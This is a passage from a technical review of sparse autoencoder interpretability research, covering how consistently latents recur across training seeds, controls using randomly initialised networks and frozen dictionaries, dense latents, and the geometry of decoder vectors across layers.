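The distribution has two peaks, with many latents recurring in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in between. About half of the latents are stable and 8–10% are unstable. The mean is about 0.75, so two of these SAEs share roughly three quarters of their latents on average. This is much higher than the 42% Paulo and Belrose found for Pythia-160M, but they used a different model, a wider dictionary and a stricter definition of a match.

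Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They tend to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while stable latents more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles, such as reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of a language model's explanations of unstable latents and 11% of its explanations of stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much each group matters by masking latents, or setting their activity to zero. They masked either *N* random stable latents or 4*N* random unstable ones, because unstable latents fire less often. At the average frequencies above, the 4*N* unstable latents fire about 1.6 times as often in total as the *N* stable ones. Even so, masking the unstable latents only slightly reduced the explained variance and modestly harmed GPT-2's predictions, while masking the stable ones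 did much more damage to both.

The type of SAE affects these shares more than one might expect, as these results for GPT-2 show:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The L1 SAE had almost no unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Training the TopK SAEs for longer reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. Width had no consistent effect. Increasing it from 16,384 to 65,536 latents lowered the stable share from 68% to 51% at one layer of Gemma 2 2B but raised it from 42% to 63% at one layer of Pythia-160M.

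Combining latents from several runs can produce a more stable dictionary with little loss of accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the ones that recurred most often. After brief training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents.

### One plane, many bases

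Two SAEs can cover the same subspace with latents that don't match, and an example in two dimensions shows why the type of SAE matters. Suppose some of a model's activations lie in a plane. One SAE covers the plane with latents pointing along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another uses the same pair rotated by 45°, which gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both can reconstruct the activation (1, 3) exactly:

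$$1\,(1,0) + 3\,(0,1) \;=\; 2.83\,(0.71,\,0.71) + 1.41\,(-0.71,\,0.71)$$

Each of the first SAE's latents has a best cosine of 0.71, so both count as matched at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.75. In four dimensions, as shown earlier, the best cosines can all fall to 0.5.

A TopK SAE with *k* = 2 can reconstruct the activation perfectly with either pair, so its loss is the same for both. An L1 penalty favours the first pair, because its activities add up to 4 and those of the second add up to 4.24. For the activation (2, 2), the sums are 4 and 2.83, so the penalty favours the second pair. The pair that an SAE with an L1 penalty learns therefore depends partly on the data, which may be why L1 SAEs agree more from run to run.

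Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of something similar in GPT-2. They took the main directions spanned by the unstable latents of one SAE and found that these directions captured the unstable latents of another SAE almost as well as those of the first. But the shared region is much bigger than a plane. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the latents spread over, is about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for stable latents.

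Gerasimov and colleagues also made artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions and put 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs trained on this data recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a plane is enough to make latents unstable, but the researchers don't claim this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

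### Whether matched latents do the same thing

Most of these studies compare only the directions that latents add to the reconstruction. Two latents could share a direction but fire on different text, such as legal documents and computer code. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two SAEs can reconstruct activations perfectly and still contain a pair of latents with identical directions that never fire together. Latents that always fire together can also point in unrelated directions.

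One proposed form of matching allows for partial overlap. A latent's energy is its average squared activity, and the method divides this energy among the latents of the other SAE in the way that minimizes total mismatch. In one small model, 99% of the energy of a latent for family words such as "mom" and "dad" was matched to a similar latent in another SAE. This made up only 55% of the second latent's energy, so the second latent also covered something else. In larger models, latents that together held only 10% of the energy accounted for 28–40% of the total mismatch between seeds. This fits the finding that disagreement is greatest among latents with little individual effect.

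Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched latents have similar effects on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution, separately removed that of its Hungarian match in another SAE, and compared how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. In one setting 12% of pairs passed, in another 41%, and in a third 70%. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches.

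Pairs of latents could fail even with a cosine above 0.7 for the encoder and decoder together. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of 512 such pairs failed. Splitting doesn't seem to be the main reason for failures. Li tried to reproduce each latent with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE, but this worked for very few of the poorly matched ones.

### Predicting stability from a single run

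Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether a classifier can identify them using statistics from one run. The main experiment used three SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with different seeds. A latent counted as stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither. The experiment excluded latents with a match in only one, which makes the classifier's task easier.

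AUROC measures a predictor's accuracy as the chance that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5. A predictor using activation frequency alone scored 0.610. One using six statistics, including frequency, average activation when active, and the latent's contribution to reconstruction, scored 0.869.

Neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, was the best single statistic, with a score of 0.816. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to rotate.

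Two checks count against the possibility that latents in crowded regions match by accident, just because the other SAE also has many latents nearby. First, when the researchers rotated the other dictionary at random, which keeps its crowding but breaks any real correspondence, crowding no longer predicted matching. Second, matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation. This doesn't conflict with the results on shared subspaces, which concern latents that fail to match.

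The classifier worked almost as well on Pythia-410M as one trained on that model. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 after the researchers rescaled the statistics, but 0.414 without rescaling, which is worse than guessing. All the SAEs for each model were trained on the data in the same order, which probably makes their latents easier to match. Paulo and Belrose also fixed the order, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

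### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that in seven of ten language models, the latents that mattered most to the model were unexpectedly less likely to recur across runs than latents overall. The paper ranked latents by how much the model's prediction loss rose when each was set to zero. In the five most affected models, only 5–11% of the top 50 latents had a match in another run, compared with 47–63% of all latents.

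They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector, mainly at a few token positions. These can make the activations vary almost entirely along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the affected models, PC1 accounts for at least 93% of the variance.

A TopK SAE can represent this direction in many ways. For example, it can reconstruct (10, 0, 0) using one latent along (1, 0, 0) with an activity of 10. It can also use two latents along (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), each with an activity of 10, because their second components cancel. An SAE trained with another seed might use (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87) instead. Any latent from one pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with any latent from the other.

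The example also shows why these latents seem so important. Zeroing one of the first pair changes the reconstruction to (5, 8.7, 0) or (5, −8.7, 0), which contains a large error in a direction the original activation didn't use. In four models, Delisle and Tan found that removing only the part of a latent outside PC1 caused 88–100% of the damage.

Removing PC1 from the activations before training the SAE and adding it back to the output raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. For existing SAEs, excluding latents partly aligned with PC1 from the ranking had a similar effect. Adding an L1 penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAE raised the share from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error.

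However, only 44–68% of all latents had a match, with or without PC1. So massive activations explain why the most important latents don't recur, but most of the dictionary's seed dependence has other causes. The result also depends on how importance is measured. When Delisle and Tan measured it by replacing a GPT-2 latent's activity with another of its non-zero values instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 had a match even without the fix. In Pythia-1.4B, the same change gave only 27.5%.

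These results seem to contradict the masking experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which stable latents mattered more. But their GPT-2 SAEs explained only about 89% of the variance. If PC1 had accounted for 97%, as it did for Delisle and Tan, reconstructing PC1 alone would have explained more than that. PC1 was probably much less dominant in the activations Gerasimov and colleagues used.

### More training data

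Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. For a variant of TopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that passed the strict test rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction came close to that of the largest run much earlier than the latents did, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents have stopped changing.

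This experiment compares amounts of data, not seeds. In two of the three matched pairs the paper describes, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries. That would be extremely unlikely with different random starts, so these runs probably shared a seed. Their agreement may therefore be higher than it would be between independent runs.

### Whether population statistics repeat

Agreement was much lower in the SAEs that Borobia and colleagues trained. Using mutual nearest neighbours, they found matches for only 1.1–3.9% of latents between seeds. They trained on 1.5 million tokens, which may be part of the reason. But Delisle and Tan matched 44–68% with 5 million tokens and a more lenient matching rule, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Borobia and colleagues also used a learning rate one-sixth of Delisle and Tan's, which might have left many latents near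 their random starting directions.

Their case for a stable population rests on the steadiness of this match rate, which had a standard deviation below 0.002 between pairs of seeds in most conditions. But this is about what chance would produce in a large dictionary. If each of 9,216 latents independently had a 2.7% chance of a match, the standard deviation would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.027 \times 0.973}{9216}} \approx 0.0017$$

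Borobia and colleagues also report that almost all latents were active in every condition. But they revived inactive latents during training, so we can infer little from this about what different seeds would produce without that step.

Li's image SAEs are better evidence for the inference because they were trained with an L1 penalty, which let L0 vary. Across five seeds in one setting, L0 ranged from 552 to 554 and unexplained variance from 10.4% to 10.5%, although only 12% of matched latents had the same effect. So at least two population statistics can repeat almost exactly even when most individual latents don't.

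| Statistic | Evidence from SAEs with different seeds |
|---|---|
| Explained variance | Repeats closely in the SAEs of Li and of Suvorikova and colleagues |
| L0 | Repeats closely in Li's L1 SAEs; fixed in advance in TopK SAEs |
| Effective dimension of stable and unstable groups | Varies little across the 96 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues |
| Link between single-run statistics and stability | A classifier fitted on one seed works almost equally well on another |
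| Histogram of activation frequencies | Assumed; only the mean follows from L0 and width |
| Distribution of token entropy | Assumed |
| Dead share | Assumed |
| Rates of splitting and absorption | Assumed |

Explained variance is a weak test when PC1 dominates. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. Two such SAEs could score almost the same and still differ considerably in what they represent outside PC1.

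The four statistics that researchers have only assumed to repeat are among the most useful for studying training. A fairly simple check would be to train several SAEs with different seeds on each checkpoint and see whether the histograms differ more between checkpoints than between seeds. This would measure the error that comes from the SAE, but not how much the statistics would change if the language model were retrained. The experiments above don't show that either, because they all kept the language model fixed.

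## Whether the statistics tell a trained network from a random one

Researchers can test whether a statistic reflects training by repeating the SAE procedure, with the same text, on a network that has the trained model's architecture but random weights. If the statistic comes out the same for both networks, it can't be evidence of training, because the text, the architecture and the SAE are enough to produce it.

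If a statistic differs between trained and random networks, the difference may not reflect anything the model has learned about language. Training also changes simple things, such as the size of the weights, and these could produce the difference.

### Pythia with random weights

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, with 32 active per token. They compared five versions of each network:

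| Version | Token embeddings (input vectors) | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Learned | Random |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training |
| Noise control | New random vector at every occurrence | Learned |

The re-randomised versions replace each weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, so the weights keep their trained scale. In the noise control, a word gets a different vector each time it appears, so nobody should be able to explain what the control's latents respond to.

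The main measure was an automated explanation score, which rates how well a language model can describe when a latent fires. Heap and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the passages on which a latent was most active and had it write a description. In the fuzzing test, they then gave it passages with certain tokens marked, and it judged from the description whether the latent fires on those tokens. In the detection variant, it judged only whether a passage contains any token that activates the latent. The score is an AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5. They scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE.

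In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Explained variance was also often similar for the trained and random networks. Training some of the SAEs on 1 billion tokens instead of 100 million gave much the same results.

In the smallest Pythia models, however, latents from random networks had noticeably lower explanation scores than those from trained networks, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

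Explanation scores also seem insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues tried much smaller SAEs with only four active latents per token. These reconstructed the activations much worse, but their explanation scores were about the same.

The re-randomised networks resembled the trained one more closely than step 0 did, especially in the total activity of the latents. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because weights at step 0 differ in size from trained weights. If so, a change between step 0 and a later checkpoint may partly reflect the growth of the weights. Researchers who study pre-training would then need a re-randomised copy of the later checkpoint to separate that growth from other effects of training.

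### Token entropy

Latents from random networks are easy to explain because many respond to a single word. In a re-randomised Pythia-6.9B, one latent fires on "Stark" in passages about Starkville, Mississippi, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and the film character Tony Stark. At step 0 of training, another latent fires on "trainers" whether the word means tennis instructors or running shoes.

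Token entropy detects this. Heap and colleagues calculate it slightly differently from the definition given earlier, using only the passages on which a latent is most active and dividing up its total activity instead of its number of firings.

Average entropy rose with depth in the trained networks. It was generally lower in the random ones, and their latents did not become more complex in later layers. This is probably because every occurrence of a word enters the network as the same vector, which the residual stream carries to later layers. Random attention layers mix in vectors from other positions, but the mixture is unrelated to meaning, so the current word's identity remains the clearest pattern for an SAE to find. Trained layers add information that many different words can share, such as the topic of the passage. This explanation also fits Xu and colleagues' finding that latents for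 single tokens exist from the start of pre-training.

The noise control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. Its latents fired on many unrelated words, and their descriptions couldn't be used to predict which ones. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower explanation scores. Only the trained network had latents that fired on many different words and were still easy to explain. The number of latents that score highly on both measures would therefore be a better indicator of training than the average of either measure.

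Entropy can also miss things a model has learned. A latent that fired on "trainers" only when the word meant shoes would have an entropy of zero, even though the network would need context to recognize that meaning. Heap and colleagues call their entropy analysis preliminary and don't treat entropy as a direct measure of abstractness.

### Other statistics that separate the two

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, compared SAEs with about 16,000 latents on the trained and step-0 (untrained) versions of Pythia-1B. Explanation scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. Sparse probing separated the two models much better. In this test, researchers choose the few latents whose activity differs most between two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and check how well a simple classifier can use them to sort new examples.

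Part of this difference comes from the models themselves rather than the SAEs. A classifier that used the whole residual stream was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The 84% also shows how much of the task depends only on which words are in the text. The random model scored higher on another test, which checks whether removing the latents for one concept leaves other concepts intact. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because they designed the tests to compare SAEs on the same model.

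Stability across seeds also distinguished a trained GPT-2 from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable, over a wide range of matching thresholds. Explanation scores could still be high. The drop in stability partly answers the worry that SAEs might learn consistent latents even from an untrained network.

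But stability across SAE seeds doesn't always indicate training. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (Neeraj and Sarkar, 2026) studies a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Besides a random network, it uses a control that shuffles each entry of the trained model's activations separately across tokens, which destroys any pattern involving several entries. At one layer, 21.9% of latents from the shuffled activations recurred with another seed, compared with 6.0% from the real ones. SAEs with different seeds easily find the simplest code for the shuffled activations, which is one latent per entry.

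Explained variance didn't separate the trained network from the random one either, but two other statistics did. The first was the share of latents that passed a causal test, which removed a latent's contribution from the activations and measured how much the model's output changed. At the last layer before the model pools its particles, 7.5% of the trained model's latents passed, compared with 0.37% for shuffled activations and 0.27% for the random network. The second was the share of latents that track known physical quantities, such as the mass of the jet. It was 14.8% for the trained model, 4.1% for shuffled activations and 0.05% for the random network.

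After Neeraj and Sarkar corrected for testing thousands of latents, no individual latent passed both of these tests and a test of recurrence across seeds. The trained model's latents still differed from the controls' as a group, which is some of the best evidence for the population view. This evidence depends on a careful choice of comparison, though. Their original causal test compared each latent with random directions, most of which hardly affect the output, so almost any latent looked important by comparison. As a result, 9–63% of ordinary latents passed when only 5% should have.

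A statistic of the decoder alone can also distinguish the networks. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measure how evenly a dictionary covers the space. Let *W* be a decoder matrix with *n* columns $w_i$, each of length 1, in *d* dimensions. The leverage of latent *i* is

$$h_i = w_i^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}w_i$$

It is low if many other latents point in similar directions and high if few do. The leverages always add up to *d*, and their unevenness is

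$$R = \frac{d}{n(n-d)}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{h_i} - n\right)$$

which is 1 when all the leverages are equal. For example, three latents spaced 120° apart in a plane each have a leverage of 2/3, which gives *R* = 1. If two of them point along (1, 0) and the third along (0, 1), the leverages are ½, ½ and 1, and *R* rises to 1.33.

For SAEs trained on a random copy of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, *R* was between 1.0038 and 1.0065. For SAEs trained on the real model, it was at least 1.0105 in all ten layers compared. So training an SAE doesn't produce this much unevenness by itself. However, the result comes from a single pair of models, and the cause could be a general change in the shape of the activations, such as a few very large entries, rather than the features the model has learned. Borobia and colleagues also point out that dead latents affect *R* even though these latents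 contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

### Why random networks give interpretable latents

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that the text is already sparse and random layers preserve this. Suppose an activation *x* is a sum of a few features with strengths $f_i$ and directions $W_i$, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix *M*. The result is

$$Mx = f_1(MW_1) + f_2(MW_2) + \dots$$

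If a layer only multiplied its input by a matrix, each feature would get a new direction but keep the same strength on every token. An SAE that recovered the features perfectly would then have the same L0 and the same histogram of activation frequencies before and after the layer. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, so this holds only approximately. Still, it is a good reason to check a random network before treating a histogram as evidence of training. Heap and colleagues did not compare these histograms, or the share of dead features, between trained and random networks.

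The other explanation is that random layers make activations sparser. To test this, sparse data and Gaussian noise with no sparse structure were each passed through a small random MLP, and SAEs were trained on the inputs and outputs. The sparse data was generated from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. On the inputs, SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the sparse data than the noise. On the outputs, the difference was much smaller, so the output of a random MLP seems fairly sparse whatever the input. Word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random MLP.

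They leave open which explanation matters more in transformers. The noise control gives some evidence that layers don't create most of the sparsity, because its reconstruction error tended to rise with depth. If each layer made activations sparser regardless of the input, the error should have fallen. This evidence is indirect, since the noise control used trained weights.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) supports the idea that structure in the input survives random layers. It describes a search for features in the raw entries of activations, without an SAE. In random copies of two language models, none of 175 features reached the paper's threshold for detection, and in a random copy of a third, 11 did. Average detection scores were still 0.60 to 0.68, above the 0.5 expected by chance. The paper attributes this to words with similar embeddings still having somewhat similar activations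 after random layers.

The sparsity of language may also explain why results for chess were different. Heap and colleagues describe an earlier study of chess models, also led by Karvonen, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. An unusual word is absent from most text, so a latent that detects it is sparse and easy to explain. Useful concepts in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or correspond to any single input, so a random network is less likely to represent them in a way an SAE can find.

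### Random dictionaries for a trained network

A different control keeps the trained language model but holds part of the SAE at or near its random starting values. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three versions. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions stay fixed, so training changes only the encoder and offsets. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights stay fixed, so training changes only each latent's threshold and what it adds to the reconstruction. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.

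They compared these with ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The table gives results for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using a TopK variant with an L0 of 160. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents between "Paris" and "Tokyo" can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its output for the language Parisians speak.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
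|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The average explanation score was 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that the usual scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

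"Match" is too strong for some of these results, because no single version does well on everything. The best frozen scores for probing and editing come from different versions. The range of scores for sparse probing is also narrow. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 at the same layer by probing the raw entries of the residual stream, so the frozen encoder's 0.64 is no better than using no SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran 30 significance tests for each score, covering five frozen versions, two types of SAE and three combinations of model and layer. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the tests could easily miss a real difference. But a few of the significant results were against frozen SAEs that barely worked, including one that explained none of the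 variance. Of the ten causal editing comparisons without a significant difference, six involved the soft-frozen decoder.

The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random, because its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to about 37° from its random start. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given feature has a cosine of about 0.1 with it. Turning that direction 37° towards the feature raises the cosine to about 0.68, which is almost enough to count as a match at the usual threshold. But when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine with the feature of only about 0.41, the probing score fell only to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68. So latents don't seem to have to point closely along the model's features to get these scores.

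Ordinary SAEs may also stay near their starting directions for much of their training. After 10% of training, one SAE had nearly reached its final explained variance, but many of its decoder vectors still had a cosine of around 0.8 with their starting directions. This could contribute to the disagreement between seeds. If two latents from different SAEs both turn towards the same feature but keep a cosine of 0.8 with unrelated starting directions, the cosine between them is at most about 0.36, which is too low to count as a match.

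### What each control rules out

Researchers can use a random network to test whether a result depends on the language model's training, and a frozen dictionary to test whether it depends on the SAE's training. High explanation scores are weak evidence of either dependence, because scores can also be high with a random network or a mostly random dictionary.

A statistic that changes little with a random, frozen dictionary can still be useful for studying how a model was trained. Sparse probing scores fell substantially when the language model was random, but often only a little when the dictionary was random. This suggests that the scores mostly measure information in the model's activations, which is what a study of training needs, although a probe without an SAE might measure it just as well.

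The most informative statistic would change when the network is random but stay the same when the SAE's dictionary is random. Token entropy differs between trained and random Pythia networks, but Korznikov and colleagues didn't measure it. If entropy still rose with depth when the decoder was frozen, the rise would be much harder to attribute to the SAE.

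## How features are distributed across layers

The average token entropy of latents rises with depth in trained Pythia models but not in random copies, so training seems to give the layers different populations of latents. Researchers can study these differences with collections of SAEs that cover every layer. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, covering four sites in each of its 32 layers at widths of about 33,000 and 131,000. Three of the sites are the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. At the fourth, a variant called a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input. Gemma Scope covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models.

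### Reconstruction and activation frequency by depth

Lieberum and colleagues compared roughly evenly spaced layers in both Gemma 2 models and found that reconstruction quality changes smoothly with depth. The kind of site also matters, but its effect differs between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, SAEs on the residual stream generally did better than those on attention or MLP outputs. In Gemma 2, explained variance was similar across sites, but residual-stream SAEs harmed the model's predictions the most.

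Explained variance can also mislead when researchers compare layers. He and colleagues calculate it without subtracting the mean activation:

$$1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x \rVert_2^2}$$

Suppose the squared error is 0.3, the variance around the mean is 1, and the mean has a squared length of 9. The score is about 0.97 without subtracting the mean and 0.70 after subtracting it. A layer with a larger mean can therefore get a higher score even if its SAE captures no more of what differs between tokens.

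The average activation frequency in Llama Scope can't vary much with depth, because every SAE has an L0 of about 50. That fixes the average at about 0.15% for the narrower dictionaries and 0.04% for the wider ones. Llama Scope also tuned training so that about 10% of latents would not activate over 100,000 tokens and fewer than 2% would activate on more than a tenth of tokens. McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs towards the same L0 targets at every layer and penalized latents that activate very often. These choices are reasonable for making useful dictionaries, but they make a flat frequency profile weak evidence about the model.

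### Dense latents

The types of latent differ more clearly between layers. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, which they call dense. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, whose layers run from 0 to 25, and found six classes:

| Class | What the latents track | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
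| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph: mainly before layer 10; text: throughout |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Mainly the last layers |
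| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Dense only in the final layer |
| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | One pair of latents, found consistently |

Dense latents in early layers mostly represent the token and its position, those in middle layers represent what the passage is about, and those in late layers prepare the output. Sparse latents seem to follow a similar pattern in early layers, where many respond to a single token.

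The context-binding latents are unusual because they have no fixed meaning. In one text, a latent in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, while its partner fired on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent of a pair and used another language model to judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the judgement was uncertain in only 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. Latents like these could have a high token entropy without representing a single abstract concept.

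The model's final matrix turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. Nullspace latents point in directions that have almost no direct effect on these scores. They can still affect the output indirectly, because the model divides the stream by its overall size before applying the matrix. Adding length in one of these directions increases that size, which shrinks all the scores and makes the predictions less certain. Removing one pair of these latents made Gemma's predictions more certain, and the effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the divisor constant.

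The alphabet class contains 21 of the dense latents in layer 25, or 20% of them. That layer's dictionary therefore has about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of its width. Each fires on more than a tenth of tokens, so together they add more than 10 to L0.

The share of dense latents is steady from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. Sun and colleagues attribute brief spikes in layers 0–4 to variation in SAE training, because the spikes disappear at stricter thresholds. They also found that the densest latents span similar subspaces within layers 0–4 and within layers 10–22, but the subspaces differ between these two groups, and those in the last few layers differ from both.

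### Whether dense latents are artefacts

Dense latents often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activity can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents for a quantity that varies in two directions, such as being early or late in a text. To measure this, Sun and colleagues multiply the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder vectors by that of their decoder vectors, and take the highest product for each latent. The product is close to 1 if both pairs of vectors are nearly opposite. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, so there may be about twice as many dense latents as quantities they represent.

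To test whether SAE training produces dense latents by itself, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from layer 25's activations and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, the new SAE still had many dense ones. They got the same result at widths of 16,384 and 32,768, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

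This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the model's activations, but weaker evidence that each one represents a feature, because many different sets of latents can span the same subspace. The dense subspace also probably contains much more of the activations' variance than the control subspace, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of density. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They ran the test only on a trained model, so it doesn't show that training created the subspace.

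Some dictionaries have far more dense latents than this. Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. Typically only 0.02–0.04% of latents fired more than 90% of the time, but in one JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model, 10.18% did. At that rate, even a dictionary of just 4,096 latents would have about 417 that are almost always on and an L0 of at least 375, so it would hardly be sparse.

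The number of such latents depends heavily on the type of SAE. The most active latent fires on about 99% of tokens in a typical ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, but on about 60% in a typical TopK SAE. Zhang and Wang suspect that unsuitable settings caused the very high L0 of some SAEs they trained. Too little pressure towards sparsity also seems the most likely explanation for the high L0 of the Pythia SAEs, which they didn't train.

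The two findings are compatible, because a model can have a small dense subspace and a badly tuned SAE can use many more dense latents than it needs to cover that subspace. Researchers could separate the two effects by training several types of SAE on the same layer and checking whether the dense latents span a similar subspace in each. The distinction matters because the ten latents that fire most often supply a median of 7.8% of all latent activity on an input.

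### The geometry of decoder vectors

Each latent's decoder vector is a point in the model's activation space, so a dictionary is a cloud of thousands of points. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, measured the shape of this cloud at different layers of Gemma 2 2B. They calculated the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, which give the variance of the points along each of a set of perpendicular axes. If the eigenvalues follow a power law, the one with rank *r* is roughly

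$$\lambda_r \propto r^{-a}$$

and a plot of log eigenvalue against log rank is a straight line with slope −*a*. A cloud that spreads equally in every direction has a slope of zero.

Li and colleagues found slopes of −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24, using the 100 largest eigenvalues. At a slope of −0.24, the largest eigenvalue is about 3 times the hundredth, and the first ten axes account for 16% of the variance along all 100. At −0.47, the ratio is about 8.7 and the share is 26%. The variance of the middle layer's latents is therefore more concentrated in a few shared directions. Li and colleagues suggest that middle layers may compress information into fewer dimensions, perhaps to represent abstract concepts efficiently.

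Feature splitting could also produce a steeper slope. This calculation counts each latent once, however rarely it fires, so if an SAE has hundreds of latents for computer code, they stretch the cloud along whatever directions they share. At layer 12, Li and colleagues grouped latents by whether they fired in the same 256-token blocks and found that latents in the same group tended to point in similar directions. One group fired mostly on code and mathematics. The link between firing together and pointing in similar directions was weaker at layer 0.

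The eigenvalues of the activations fall more slowly than those of the decoder vectors, so the slope doesn't simply reflect the shape of the activations. But the main comparison was with a cloud of points that spreads equally in every direction, and almost any structured dictionary would differ from that. SAEs trained on a copy of Gemma with random weights would be a better control.

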